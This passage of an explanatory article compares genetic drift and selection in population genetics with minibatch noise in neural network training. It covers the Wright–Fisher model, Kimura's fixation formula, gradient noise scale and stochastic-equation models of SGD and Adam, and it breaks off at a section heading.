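# Selection and Drift in Neural Network Training: Which Learned Behaviours Survive by Chance

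## Selection and drift in evolution, and the chance element in training

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers little by little until the network does well on some measure of performance. Two networks trained on the same data with the same settings can still behave differently. They may get similar scores but disagree about particular cases, or one may have a habit that the other lacks. This is largely because each training step uses a small random sample of the data, so what a network learns depends partly on luck as well as on what improved its performance.

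Evolutionary biologists have studied a similar mixture of selection and chance for about a century. A gene can spread through a population by selection, because it helps its carriers reproduce, or by drift, because its carriers happen to have more offspring for reasons unrelated to the gene. Population genetics, the mathematical theory of how the genetic make-up of populations changes, gives exact answers to questions such as how often a useful gene dies out by chance.

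### How training works and where chance enters

The adjustable numbers in a network are its weights, and a large language model has billions or more. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. For a model that predicts text, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. It points in the direction where a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. The learning rate sets how far they move at each step.

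Computing the gradient on all the data at every step would take far too much compute, so training programs use a small random batch of examples, called a minibatch, instead. In this method, stochastic gradient descent, the new weights equal the old weights minus the learning rate times the minibatch gradient. The minibatch gradient equals the full gradient when averaged over all possible minibatches, but it is off by some random amount in any one step. Suppose one training example in 10,000 bears on a certain behaviour and each minibatch holds 100 examples. About 99 steps in 100 then include no such example, and in those steps the behaviour changes only as a side effect of learning something else.

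Reinforcement learning replaces the known right answer with a reward, a score for what the network does. The network's policy is the set of probabilities it assigns to its possible actions or responses. Training raises the probability of responses that received a higher reward than usual and lowers the probability of those that received a lower one. Sampling responses from the policy adds another source of chance, because training cannot reward a response that is never sampled, however good it would have been.

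Computers generate this randomness from a starting number, the seed, which determines such things as the initial weights and the order of the data. A run is one complete execution of a training procedure. Changing the seed gives a different run, but runs with the same seed can also differ, because processors add many numbers in parallel and the order of the additions, which slightly affects rounding, can vary. These tiny differences can grow over many steps.

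In training, selection is change that occurs because a behaviour affects the loss or the reward. Drift is change caused by random sampling, whether or not the behaviour has such an effect. A single network is not a breeding population, so results from biology apply to training only to the extent that their mathematics does.

### Discriminate and indiscriminate sampling

Iglesias-Ramas, Lipani and Allen (2024), in *Population genetics*, name three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, offspring inherit the differences, and the differences affect how many offspring an individual has. In their example, birds prefer to eat red beetles, so dark beetles leave more offspring and the population darkens.

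Drift also needs inherited differences, but they need not affect survival or reproduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* explains it with a blindfolded person drawing coloured balls from an urn. A large handful will closely match the proportions of colours in the urn, but a small one may not. If each new urn is stocked from a small handful drawn from the last, the proportions change at random from one urn to the next. The philosopher John Beatty called this kind of blind drawing indiscriminate sampling, in contrast to the discriminate sampling of someone who picks balls by colour. In a population, the sampling determines which individuals become parents and how many offspring each one has.

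Snails are the usual test case. In the 1950s, biologists argued over why some populations of the land snail *Cepaea nemoralis* are mostly yellow and others mostly pink or brown. Jeler's *Two kinds of drift?* takes a simpler example from a textbook, in which brown and yellow snails live in a cow pasture. If there are 50 of each and the cows crush 14 yellow snails and 6 brown ones, 55% of the survivors are brown, even though colour did not affect where the cows stepped.

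Everyone would call that drift, but philosophers disagree about why. Roberta Millstein holds that drift is a process of sampling in which inherited physical differences play no causal part in who reproduces. Robert Brandon also looks at the outcome, and defines drift as a deviation from the expected levels of reproduction due to sampling error. Suppose the cows happen to crush ten snails of each colour. On Millstein's account drift took place but had no visible effect, while on Brandon's there was no drift. Or suppose that birds hunt the snails by sight and find the yellow ones more easily, but in one unusual year catch more brown ones. Brandon would call the deviation drift. Millstein would call it selection with an improbable result, since colour did affect which snails were caught. Jeler argues that both accounts describe something real. In his view, one sort of drift comes from circumstances,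 such as standing under a hoof, and involves a process separate from selection. The other arises because a trait can make survival more probable but never certain.

The probability that a useful variant disappears is the same under either label, but the dispute does affect what one can learn from a single case. Elliott Sober compared dividing one evolutionary outcome between selection and drift to asking, when a fair coin lands heads six times in ten tosses, how much of that result was due to the coin's fairness and how much to the number of tosses. That question has no answer, but one can find out how the range of outcomes over many repetitions changes when the advantage or the sample size changes.

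### The Wright–Fisher model

The standard model of drift is the Wright-Fisher model, named after Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher, two founders of population genetics. In its simplest version, the population has a fixed number N of haploid individuals, which carry one copy of each gene, as many bacteria do. The gene of interest has two variants, A and a. Each generation entirely replaces the one before it. For each of the N offspring, a parent is drawn at random from the previous generation, with replacement, and the offspring copies that parent's variant. One individual may therefore have several offspring and another none.

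The selection coefficient s measures the advantage of carrying A. A carrier of A is 1 + s times as likely to be drawn as a carrier of a, so s = 0.01 means a 1% advantage. If a fraction x of the population carries A, each draw gives A with probability x(1 + s) / (x(1 + s) + 1 − x), the expression in *A Tutorial of the Poisson Random Field Model in Population Genetics*. The number of A carriers in the next generation then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. Once A has either no copies or all N, resampling cannot change the count, so *Exponential Integral Solutions for Fixation Time in Wright-Fisher Model With Selection* (2022) treats 0 and N as absorbing states. Fixation is the state in which one variant has displaced all the others.

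In a population of 1,000 individuals, half of them carrying a variant A with a 1% advantage, selection adds an average of 2.5 copies of A in the next generation. The typical random change, one standard deviation of the binomial, is about 16 copies, so chance has much more effect than selection over a single generation. But selection favours A every time, while the random changes partly cancel. The effect of selection therefore grows in proportion to the number of generations, and the effect of drift only with its square root. By this rough calculation, the two are equal after about 40 generations, at around 100 copies each. With an advantage of 0.1%, they would take about 4,000 generations to become equal. Drift alone will usually have carried one variant or the other to fixation long before then, so even a permanent advantage can act too slowly to determine which variant survives.

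Consider a population of N individuals without selection or mutation, where diversity is the probability that two individuals picked at random carry different variants. Two offspring have the same parent with probability 1/N, in which case they carry the same variant. Otherwise they have different parents and differ as often as two members of the parents' generation do. Drift therefore multiplies expected diversity by 1 − 1/N in each generation. As *Population genetics of identity by descent* (2014) points out, this decay is exponential and faster in small populations. Expected diversity halves in about 690 generations when N is 1,000, and in fewer than seven when N is 10. A very large population loses diversity more slowly, but under these assumptions it also ends up with a single variant.

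### How likely an advantageous variant is to take over

The central result is a formula for the probability that a variant will reach fixation. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, derived it by treating the frequency of the variant as a quantity that changes smoothly and randomly. Let u(p) be the probability of eventual fixation for a variant that now has frequency p. One generation later the frequency will be slightly different, and u(p) must equal the average of u over the possible new frequencies. For small changes this condition becomes

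M u′ + ½ V u″ = 0,

where M is the mean change in frequency per generation and V is the variance of that change. In the haploid Wright–Fisher model M is close to s p(1 − p), and V is close to p(1 − p)/N. The factor p(1 − p) cancels, leaving u″ = −2Ns u′. A variant with frequency 0 has no chance of fixation and a variant with frequency 1 already has it, so u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. The solution is

u(p) = (1 − e^(−2Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

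Kimura worked through the case of a diploid population, in which every individual has two copies of each gene. The variance is then half as large, and 4Ns replaces the 2Ns used here.

A new variant begins as one copy, so p = 1/N. The table shows the variant's chance of taking over at three population sizes, calculated from this formula.

| Selection coefficient s | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
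|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0.32% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| −0.001 | 0.90% | 0.03% | practically 0 |
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.001 | 1.10% | 0.23% | 0.20% |
| 0.01 | 2.29% | 1.98% | 1.98% |

The value in the s = 0 row can be found without a formula, using an intuitive argument from Krug (2018), *Population Genetics and Evolution*. If nobody has an advantage, one member of today's population will eventually be the ancestor of everyone, and each member is equally likely to be that one. In a population of 1,000, each member's chance is therefore 0.1%. A 0.1% advantage roughly doubles this chance of fixation, and a 0.1% handicap cuts it to a third, so a harmful variant still sometimes becomes fixed. A 1% advantage raises the chance to 2%, twenty times the baseline, but a variant with that advantage still dies out 98 times in 100.

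Nearly all of a new variant's risk of being lost comes while it has few copies. A single neutral copy has a 36.8% chance of leaving no copies in the next generation. For a copy with a 1% advantage the figure is 36.4%, so the advantage makes little difference at first. Bürger (2026), in *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes*, recalls how J. B. S. Haldane reached the figure of 2s by following only these early generations. While copies are few they do not interfere with one another, and each leaves a random number of offspring with a mean of 1 + s. If S is the probability that the line descending from one copy survives for ever, then the line dies out only if the lines of all its offspring do, which gives 1 − S = e^(−(1+s)S). For small s the solution is close to S = 2s, which does not depend on population size. A variant's chance of fixation rises quickly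 as it spreads. In a population of 1,000, a variant with a 1% advantage has a 63% chance of fixation when it has reached 50 copies, and 86% when it has reached 100.

Kimura also considered an advantage that varies at random from one generation to the next. If the average advantage is small compared with the variance of these fluctuations, even a very large population can lose a variant that is useful on average. In his example, a variant that starts at a frequency of 1% and has an average advantage of a tenth of the variance has about a 3% chance of taking over. Strictly speaking, this is not drift, because the variant affects reproduction in every generation, sometimes helping and sometimes hurting.

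### Why identical starting points diverge

Selection alone does not make outcomes repeatable. Suppose several useful mutations are available, each rare enough that one has time to take over before the next appears. Krug shows that each mutation's probability of fixing first is then its selection coefficient divided by the sum of all the coefficients. For three mutations with selection coefficients of 3%, 2% and 1%, the probabilities are one half, one third and one sixth. Two initially identical populations will fix the same mutation first only 39% of the time, although every step in both is an improvement. With m equally good mutations, the figure is 1/m. Large differences between the coefficients raise it. Krug describes measurements on 48 mutations that protect bacteria against an antibiotic, in which the predicted repeatability rose with the dose.

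In very large populations, by contrast, useful mutations fail mostly because they compete with each other. A second mutation arises while the first is still spreading, raises the population's average fitness and so cancels part of the first one's advantage. Biologists call this clonal interference. It is common in the long-running experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve genetically identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. Krug estimates that a mutation there takes about 2,000 times as long to spread as the next successful candidate takes to appear.

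### Effective population size

Real populations depart from the Wright–Fisher model because their numbers rise and fall and some individuals have far more offspring than others. Biologists account for this with the effective population size, Nₑ, which Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, define as the size of the Wright–Fisher population that experiences drift at the same rate. Their example is a population of 1,000 that shrank to 10 individuals ten generations ago and then recovered. Its effective size is about 92, the harmonic mean of nine generations at 1,000 and one at 10, so the single small generation largely determines the result. For humans, they give a genetic effective size of around 10,000, compared with an actual population of almost 8 billion.

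When the population size N is constant, the effective size Nₑ is (N − 1)/σ², where σ² is the variance in the number of offspring per individual. In the Wright–Fisher model that variance is close to 1, so Nₑ and N nearly agree. If a few individuals leave most of the offspring and the variance is 10, a population of 1,000 drifts like one of 100. Kimura's formula then has Nₑ in its exponents, the form that *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* uses, while the starting frequency of a single copy remains 1/N. Noisier reproduction has the same effect as weaker selection. In this population, a variant with a 1% advantage has a 0.23% chance of fixation, exactly the chance that a 0.1% advantage would give it if Nₑ were 1,000.

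This also explains why textbooks differ on how likely a single copy of a useful variant is to take over. In the Moran model, a common alternative to Wright–Fisher, individuals reproduce and die one at a time. The variance in offspring number is about 2, the effective size is half the head count, and the copy takes over with probability s, rather than 2s as in Wright–Fisher. Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, therefore put the chance that a variant with a 1% advantage dies out at 99%.

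Deffner and colleagues apply the concept of effective size to skills and customs that people learn from one another. When many learners copy a handful of role models, the effective size falls. They also warn that a population can have more than one effective size. For example, if two parents, one with variant A and one with variant B, produce a huge number of offspring at random, any two offspring have the same parent about half the time. The effective size is therefore tiny when measured by shared ancestry. But the two variants stay close to 50% each, so the effective size is very large when measured by change in frequency. Anyone who uses effective size in a new field has to say which measure of drift it is meant to reproduce.

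Biologists can look for drift by comparing populations of different sizes. Selection and drift can both turn a snail population yellow, but only drift should produce more varied outcomes among small populations than among large ones. Maxime Lamotte examined more than 900 populations of the snail *Cepaea nemoralis* and found more variation among the small ones. He took this as evidence that drift played a substantial role, though he accepted that selection for camouflage mattered too. In 1957, Theodosius Dobzhansky and Olga Pavlovsky tested the effect of size experimentally and found that outcomes varied more among replicate populations started from fewer founders. Both methods require many populations of known size. Fisher and E. B. Ford argued in 1947 that the year-to-year swings in a moth population were too large to be caused by drift. Wright replied that they had no population counts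 for the years in which the swings were significant, so the population might have crashed in those years, and drift could then have caused the swings.

### Nearly neutral variants and the drift barrier

In the 1960s Motoo Kimura proposed the neutral theory of molecular evolution, which holds that most of the changes biologists were finding in genes and proteins had no effect on fitness and had spread by drift. Under this theory, selection still removes the many harmful mutations and fixes the few useful ones. The theory also implies that the rate at which neutral changes accumulate doesn't depend on population size. If each individual has a neutral mutation with probability U per generation, a population of N produces NU of them on average, and each reaches fixation with probability 1/N, so neutral changes accumulate at rate U.

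Tomoko Ohta gave a larger role to mutations with slight effects. In her nearly neutral theory, many mutations are a little harmful or, in later versions, a little useful, but the effect is too small to outweigh drift. The same mutation can be nearly neutral in one population and not in another, because the balance between selection and drift depends on the product of effective population size and selection coefficient. In the table above, a new variant with s = −0.001 is almost as likely as a neutral one to spread through the whole population when N is 100, but has practically no chance of doing so when N is 10,000.

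Biologists often say that selection dominates drift when this product is well above some threshold and that drift dominates when it is well below. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists 1/4, 1/2 and 1 as proposed thresholds. Hayley Clatterbuck, Elliott Sober and Richard Lewontin reject the comparison. They argue that population size and selection coefficient together determine a single distribution of outcomes, and that one can make either look like the stronger influence by choosing how much to change each. Brandon and Lenore Fleming reply that biologists have field evidence of drift overriding selection, obtained by methods that do not rely on this product alone. The objection does count against a sharp threshold, because Kimura's formula has no jump, but the product is still useful in practice. Helpful and harmful variants take over at almost the same rate when it is well below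 1, while harmful ones almost never take over when it is well above 1.

The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch argued that drift limits how good a trait can get. As a trait approaches perfection, each further improvement usually brings a smaller advantage than the one before. Eventually the advantage is so small that whether the improvement spreads depends on drift, and slightly harmful mutations undo progress as fast as selection makes it. Lynch calls this limit the drift barrier, and used it to explain why species with small effective populations tend to copy their DNA less accurately than species with large ones. In a made-up example, the first refinement of a trait has an advantage s of 10%, the next 5%, and so on by halves, and the barrier is where 2Nₑs = 1. The first refinement to fall below the barrier is the ninth when the effective population size is 1,000, and the nineteenth when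 it is a million. Reducing drift a thousandfold therefore allows ten more refinements, each of them tiny.

A useless trait can also spread without drift. A neutral variant may sit on the same chromosome as a useful mutation and become more common along with it, which biologists call hitchhiking. Chance determines which neutral variant hitchhikes and when. John Gillespie named the resulting loss of variety genetic draft, and argued that it depends less on population size than drift does and matters more in evolution. Both processes reduce variety, but only drift produces small fluctuations from each generation to the next.

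### The other meaning of "drift"

Mathematicians and physicists use the word "drift" for something close to the opposite. When the population is large and the changes per generation are small, the Wright–Fisher model approaches a continuous random process, a limit that *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (2017) works out for the neutral case. With selection included, the change dp in the frequency of a variant over a short time dt is

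dp = s p(1 − p) dt + √(p(1 − p)/N) dW,

where dW is a small random shock with mean zero. The term with dt is the average, predictable part of the change, and stochastic calculus calls it the drift. Here it contains selection and nothing else. Genetic drift is in the other term, the noise. *Brownian motion*, a review written for physicists, remarks that in its own vocabulary genetic drift "is actually no drift at all". Biological papers can switch between the two senses as well: *Selection Against Demographic Stochasticity in Age-Structured Populations* (2007) gives the name "drift" to the coefficient that holds the difference in growth rate between two genotypes, which is selection.

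"Mean term" is a safer name for the predictable part, because "drift" can confuse anyone reading about neural networks. Papers that describe training with a stochastic equation follow the mathematicians and call this part the drift. In these papers, "the drift outweighs the noise" means that the systematic push of the gradient is stronger than the randomness of the minibatches. A population geneticist would describe the same finding as selection outweighing drift.

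## Minibatch noise as a diffusion added to gradient flow

Neural network training approximately follows an equation of the same form as the one for a gene's frequency. The mean term comes from the gradient on all the data, and the noise term comes from the minibatches. The equation can be used to calculate how far networks that start out identical drift apart during training, and how long a weak gradient takes to outweigh the noise. It fails at some of the learning rates and batch sizes used in practice.

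### From a training step to a stochastic equation

Let θ be the list of a network's weights, L(θ) the loss on all the data and ∇L(θ) its gradient. Gradient flow is the path the weights would take if they moved smoothly in the direction of steepest descent:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ).

There is no chance in this equation, so two networks with the same starting weights follow the same path. Stochastic gradient descent moves in steps instead. With learning rate η and minibatches of B examples, one step is

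θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η(∇L(θₖ) + ξₖ),

where ξₖ is the minibatch noise. Its mean is zero and its covariance is Σ/B. Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the gradients of single examples: it holds the variance of the gradient for each weight and the covariance for each pair of weights. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, note that the factor 1/B is exact only if the examples are independent draws. For draws without replacement from a dataset of D examples the factor is about 1/B − 1/D, so the noise disappears when the batch is the whole dataset.

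To move to continuous time, let each step last η units of time. The average motion then matches gradient flow. One unit of time contains 1/η steps, and each adds noise with covariance η²Σ/B. Covariances of independent shocks add up, so the total per unit of time is ηΣ/B. The continuous process with this average motion and this amount of noise is

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(η/B) Σ(θ)^(1/2) dW.

As in the equation for gene frequency, the dt term is the mean change and the dW term is the noise. Here dW is a list of independent shocks, one per weight, each with variance dt. Multiplying by Σ^(1/2), the matrix square root of Σ, gives the shocks the variances and correlations of real minibatch noise, and the factor √(η/B) sets their overall strength. *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018) starts from a similar informal argument and then makes it rigorous.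 Some papers define Σ as the covariance of the whole minibatch gradient, which already includes the 1/B, so they write √η instead of √(η/B).

### A single weight, and why η/B is a temperature

Consider one weight θ with loss ½hθ², a parabola whose lowest point is at zero. The curvature h measures how sharply the loss rises on either side, and σ² is the variance of the gradient between examples. The equation becomes

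dθ = −hθ dt + σ√(η/B) dW.

Imagine many runs from the same starting point, and let V be the variance of θ across them. The pull towards zero reduces V at the rate 2hV, while the noise adds ησ²/B per unit of time. These balance when

V = ησ²/(2Bh).

McCandlish and colleagues use the many-weight version of this formula. If h is zero, nothing pulls the weight back, so V grows by η²σ²/B with every step and reaches η²σ²k/B after k steps.

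With η = 0.1, B = 100, σ = 1 and a curvature of 1, the starting point stops affecting the weight within a few dozen steps, and the weight's typical distance from the minimum is then about 0.02 (one standard deviation). With a curvature of 0.01, the typical distance is 0.22 and settling takes a few thousand steps. With no curvature, the typical distance from the start is 1 after 10,000 steps and 10 after a million. Lowering the learning rate late in training, as is common, shrinks the spread in the curved cases because the slope still pulls the weight back. In the flat case, it slows further wandering but does not bring the weight back towards its starting point.

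In *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference in vision and language models. They found that the variance of the weights levelled off along sharply curved directions but kept growing along nearly flat ones.

The formula for V also shows why η/B is called a "temperature". When heat jostles a particle in a bowl, the particle's spread is proportional to the temperature divided by the bowl's stiffness. In the formula, η/B replaces the temperature and h replaces the stiffness. Halving the learning rate and doubling the batch size have the same effect on the final spread, but halving the learning rate also doubles the number of steps the network needs to cover the same distance.

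This suggests that the learning rate should change in proportion to the batch size, which practitioners call the linear scaling rule. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known success of large batches. Goyal and colleagues increased the batch size for training an image classifier from 256 to 8,192 and the number of processors from 8 to 256. Training time fell from 29 hours to one, with the same accuracy.

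### How minibatch noise differs from heat

Minibatch noise varies in strength with direction and with position in weight space, unlike thermal noise at a uniform temperature. Ignashin and colleagues review evidence that it is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most. If σ² is proportional to the curvature h, then h cancels out of V = ησ²/(2Bh), and the weights spread equally far in steep and flat directions once the spread has settled. Thermal noise would spread them further in the flatter directions. An earlier study by Feng and Tu even found smaller fluctuations in the flatter directions.

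The noise also changes as the weights move. When a network fits every training example perfectly, the gradient of each example is zero and so is the noise. A network with more weights than training examples also has directions in which no example's gradient has a component, so minibatch sampling adds no noise there. *Stochastic Differential Equations models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) therefore argues that a model of training on a fixed dataset must reproduce the shape of the noise as well as its size. A network can get stuck where the noise vanishes, unlike a particle, which heat could always dislodge.

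### The gradient noise scale

McCandlish and colleagues introduced a measure of how noisy gradients are. In its simple form, the gradient noise scale is

B_simple = tr(Σ)/|G|²,

where G is the full gradient, |G| is its length and tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of the gradient over all the weights. The average squared length of the minibatch noise is tr(Σ)/B, so the noise is as large as the signal when the batch size equals the noise scale.

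The noise scale can also be read as the number of examples needed for the gradient to move the weights as far as the noise does. If the gradient stays roughly constant for k steps, it moves the weights by kη|G|, while the noise moves them by about η√(k tr(Σ)/B). These distances are equal when kB, the number of examples used, reaches B_simple. With a noise scale of 10,000 and batches of 100, this takes 100 steps, whatever the learning rate.

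A more exact form, B_noise = tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG), takes account of curvature through the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. With the best learning rate for each batch size, one step lowers the loss by

ΔL = ΔL_max/(1 + B_noise/B),

where ΔL_max is the improvement from a noise-free gradient. Well below the noise scale, doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per step. Well above it, doubling the batch achieves almost nothing. The turning point is the critical batch size, which McCandlish and colleagues define as the batch size at which training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. They compared it with the simple noise scale on a range of tasks, including these:

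| Task | Noise scale, early | Noise scale, average | Critical batch size, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), images | 50 | 900 | 200 |
| Photographs (ImageNet), images | 4,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| Text (Billion Word), tokens | 1,000 | 150,000 | 100,000 |
| The video game Dota, one against one, frames | 100,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |

The noise scale is within about a factor of ten of the critical batch size in all four cases. The noise scale grows during training because the full gradient shrinks while the gradients of individual examples continue to differ.

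The noise scale also depends on the temperature. McCandlish and colleagues briefly cut η/B to a sixteenth of its value by lowering the learning rate, enlarging the batch, or both. Each time, the noise scale rose about sixteenfold, and it fell back when they restored the settings. At a lower temperature the weights sit closer to the minimum, where the full gradient is smaller.

### Measuring the noise scale in pretraining

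Large training runs split each batch among many processors, so measuring the noise scale takes little extra computation. Each processor computes a gradient on its own share of the batch, and the program averages them. The expected squared length of a gradient from a batch of size B is |G|² + tr(Σ)/B, so measurements at two batch sizes are enough to find |G|² and tr(Σ). Suppose the squared length is 5 for shares of 32 examples and 1.5 for the full batch of 256. Then |G|² is 1, tr(Σ) is 128, and the noise scale, tr(Σ)/|G|², is 128 examples.

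*OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this method in 433 training runs with models of up to a billion weights. The noise scale reached about a million tokens for language models, tens of thousands of images for classifiers and hundreds of images for image generators. Models of different sizes had similar noise scales at the same loss. In one comparison, raising the learning rate by factors of 8 and 16 changed the measured noise scale by nearly a factor of ten.

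It is more doubtful whether the noise scale predicts the critical batch size. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) directly measured the critical batch size of two language models, with 1 and 7 billion weights. They trained several copies of each model from saved checkpoints, using different batch sizes, for 2 billion more tokens each, and looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably worsen the loss. The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower than the measured values, and in the larger model it did not follow the same trend.

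Aach and colleagues also found the noise scale too low for language models and image generators, though by much less, and too high for classifiers. The disagreement comes partly from definitions, since Merrill and colleagues asked whether the loss recovers, while Aach and colleagues counted the extra steps needed. Another likely cause is that the simple formula assumes the loss curves equally in all directions. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) treats the noise scale as a useful intuition, not an exact estimate of the critical batch size. Developers do act on the general pattern of growth. *LIBRA* (2026) reports that Meta raised the batch size for Llama 3 from 4 million to 16 million tokens during training, and that DeepSeek and MiniMax followed similar schedules.

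A single noise scale for the whole network also hides large differences between directions, as McCandlish and colleagues acknowledge. In the earlier case, only one training example in 10,000 is relevant to a behaviour. Suppose each such example pushes the relevant weight by 1 and the others don't push it. The noise scale in that direction is then about 10,000 examples. If the other examples also push the weight by 0.1, up or down at random, the noise scale rises to about a million. At 100 examples per batch, the consistent push then needs 10,000 steps to overtake the noise, instead of 100.

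### Measuring noise in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the noise comes from both the choice of prompts and the sampled responses. Li, Wang and colleagues estimated it from the length of the minibatch gradient, which falls as one over the square root of the batch size if the gradient is nearly all noise and stays the same if it is nearly all signal. They trained a language model with 30 billion weights on mathematics problems using GRPO, a method that scores each response against others to the same prompt. As the batch grew from 64 to 1,024 prompts, with eight responses per prompt, the gradient's length fell almost as fast as it would for pure noise, so even updates based on 8,192 responses were mostly noise.

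The pattern began to break down at larger batches. Going from 2,048 to 4,096 prompts multiplied the length by 0.82, whereas pure noise would have given 0.71. Training at these two batch sizes also took about 60% more responses to reach the same score.

Some methods reduce the noise by training a critic, a second network that predicts future reward. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) points out that an imperfect critic can also bias the updates, and that larger batches do not correct this bias.

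### What the equation leaves out

The equation reproduces only the mean and covariance of the minibatch noise. In the example of the rare behaviour, most steps bring no direct push and a few bring a large one, which is far from a normal distribution, although the sum over many thousands of steps comes close to one. Researchers disagree about how common such heavy-tailed noise is. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, tested whether it matters by training an image classifier with normally distributed noise of the same covariance as the minibatch noise. The classifier reached 89.3% accuracy on new images, compared with 89.4% with ordinary minibatches and 75.5% without noise. The shape of the distribution hardly affected overall accuracy, but this test could not show whether it affects rare behaviours.

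The equation is also not a continuous-time limit of training, because if the learning rate η goes to zero at a fixed batch size, the noise term disappears and only gradient flow remains. Ankirchner and Perko (2024) note that gradient flow already approximates stochastic gradient descent with an error proportional to η. According to *A continuous-time analysis of distributed stochastic gradient* (2018), the equation with noise has an error of the same order, and a small correction to the mean term reduces it to order η².

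These errors are in averages over many runs, such as the mean loss at a given time. The equation does not predict the path of any single run. Averages are useful for studying how much runs differ, but an error of order η can exceed the probability of a rare outcome. If the approximation may be off by one percentage point, it cannot distinguish an outcome that occurs in one run in 1,000 from one that never occurs.

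### Breakdown at large learning rates

The one-weight example can be solved exactly for discrete steps. Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh and then adds noise, so the variance settles at

V = ησ²/(Bh(2 − ηh)).

The stochastic equation underestimates this variance by 5% when ηh is 0.1 and by half when ηh is 1. When ηh is 2 or more, each step overshoots the minimum by at least the distance it started from, so the true variance grows without limit, while the equation still predicts a modest variance. The equation is very accurate for small steps. In a model of this kind with many weights, *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) found nearly identical losses from the exact formula, the stochastic equation and simulated training.

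Schmid and Murray (2026) note in *Stochastic learning flow* that networks trained by gradient descent typically operate where the learning rate times the largest curvature is close to 2, the value above which training becomes unstable. They derived equations for the mean and covariance of the weights that keep the effects of finite steps, including this instability. The equations predicted the average path of small networks better than gradient flow did, but failed where the distribution of weights was far from normal. Ignashin and colleagues add that curvature varies between minibatches, which makes training unstable at lower learning rates than the average curvature would suggest.

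Li, Malladi and Arora found a way to test the approximation on full-sized networks. Simulating the stochastic equation directly would require computing the full gradient and the noise covariance at every tiny step. Their method divides the learning rate by a number l and combines two minibatch gradients so that the mean stays the same but the noise variance is l times as large. This keeps the noise per unit of time unchanged, and the process approaches the stochastic equation as l grows. If the results do not change as l increases, the equation describes ordinary training well.

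For an image classifier with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.8, the results did not change. With a batch size of 1,024 and a learning rate of 6.4, they moved away from those of ordinary training, although η/B was the same. Temperature is therefore not enough to describe a run with large batches, because the average squared size of a step has two parts, one from the noise and one from the full gradient, and the equation's noise term includes only the first. Normalisation layers, a common component, make a network's output independent of the overall size of the weights. Li, Malladi and Arora proved that for networks with these layers, the approximation must fail once the full gradient is too large compared with the noise.

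### Three regimes of training

In *On the different regimes of stochastic gradient descent*, Sclocchi and Wyart (2023) studied when temperature affects the training of a perceptron, a classifier with a single layer of weights. Their perceptron learns to fit every training example by some margin. When batches are small and the temperature is high enough, noise dominates and drives the weights that carry no information about the right answer to a size proportional to η/B. The informative weights must then grow even larger to fit the data. Below a threshold temperature set by the margin, training behaves like ordinary gradient descent.

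The third regime appears when the batch size and learning rate are both large. The first step then makes the weights larger than the noise would have, and largely determines their final size. The batch size at which this happens grows as a power of the number of training examples, with a larger exponent for harder problems. In one of Sclocchi and Wyart's cases the exponent is ½, so quadrupling the data doubles the largest batch size at which the temperature governs training. They found the same three regimes in deeper networks trained on images of digits and everyday objects.

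### Adam

Most language models train with Adam, which divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the typical size of its gradient. When noise dominates, that size is about σ/√B, so Adam behaves like stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of η√B/σ. Quadrupling the batch size doubles this effective learning rate, so η only needs to double, not quadruple, to keep the effective temperature the same. Aach and colleagues found nearly identical noise-scale curves in language models and image generators when they scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. The rule also worked in the reinforcement learning runs of Li, Wang and colleagues up to 1,024 prompts per batch. When they doubled the batch size without changing the learning rate, the model needed 67% more responses to reach the same score.

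A stochastic equation for Adam has to track the running averages as well as the weights. *A Stochastic–Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (2026) derives one that reduces to the equation for stochastic gradient descent in a limiting case. *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) proves that its equation for Adam has an error of order η, but only from some time after the start, because the equation breaks down at time zero.

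Under such methods, noise scatters the weights, as it does in plain stochastic gradient descent, but it also weakens the systematic push on them. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) derives the equation for SignSGD, a simpler relative of Adam that uses only the sign of each weight's gradient. The equation's mean term depends on how often the minibatches give the same sign. If 51% of them push a weight down and 49% push it up, the average push is only 2% of a full step, however large the individual gradients are.

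## How closely training noise corresponds to genetic drift

The equations for how a gene variant's frequency and a network's weights change both combine a systematic push with random shocks. The equation for a speck of dust jostled by water molecules has the same form, so the similarity is little evidence that training noise acts like genetic drift. To apply a result such as Kimura's fixation formula to training, one has to identify which quantity corresponds to a variant's frequency and check that the noise in that quantity behaves like drift.

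### What could stand for a gene's frequency

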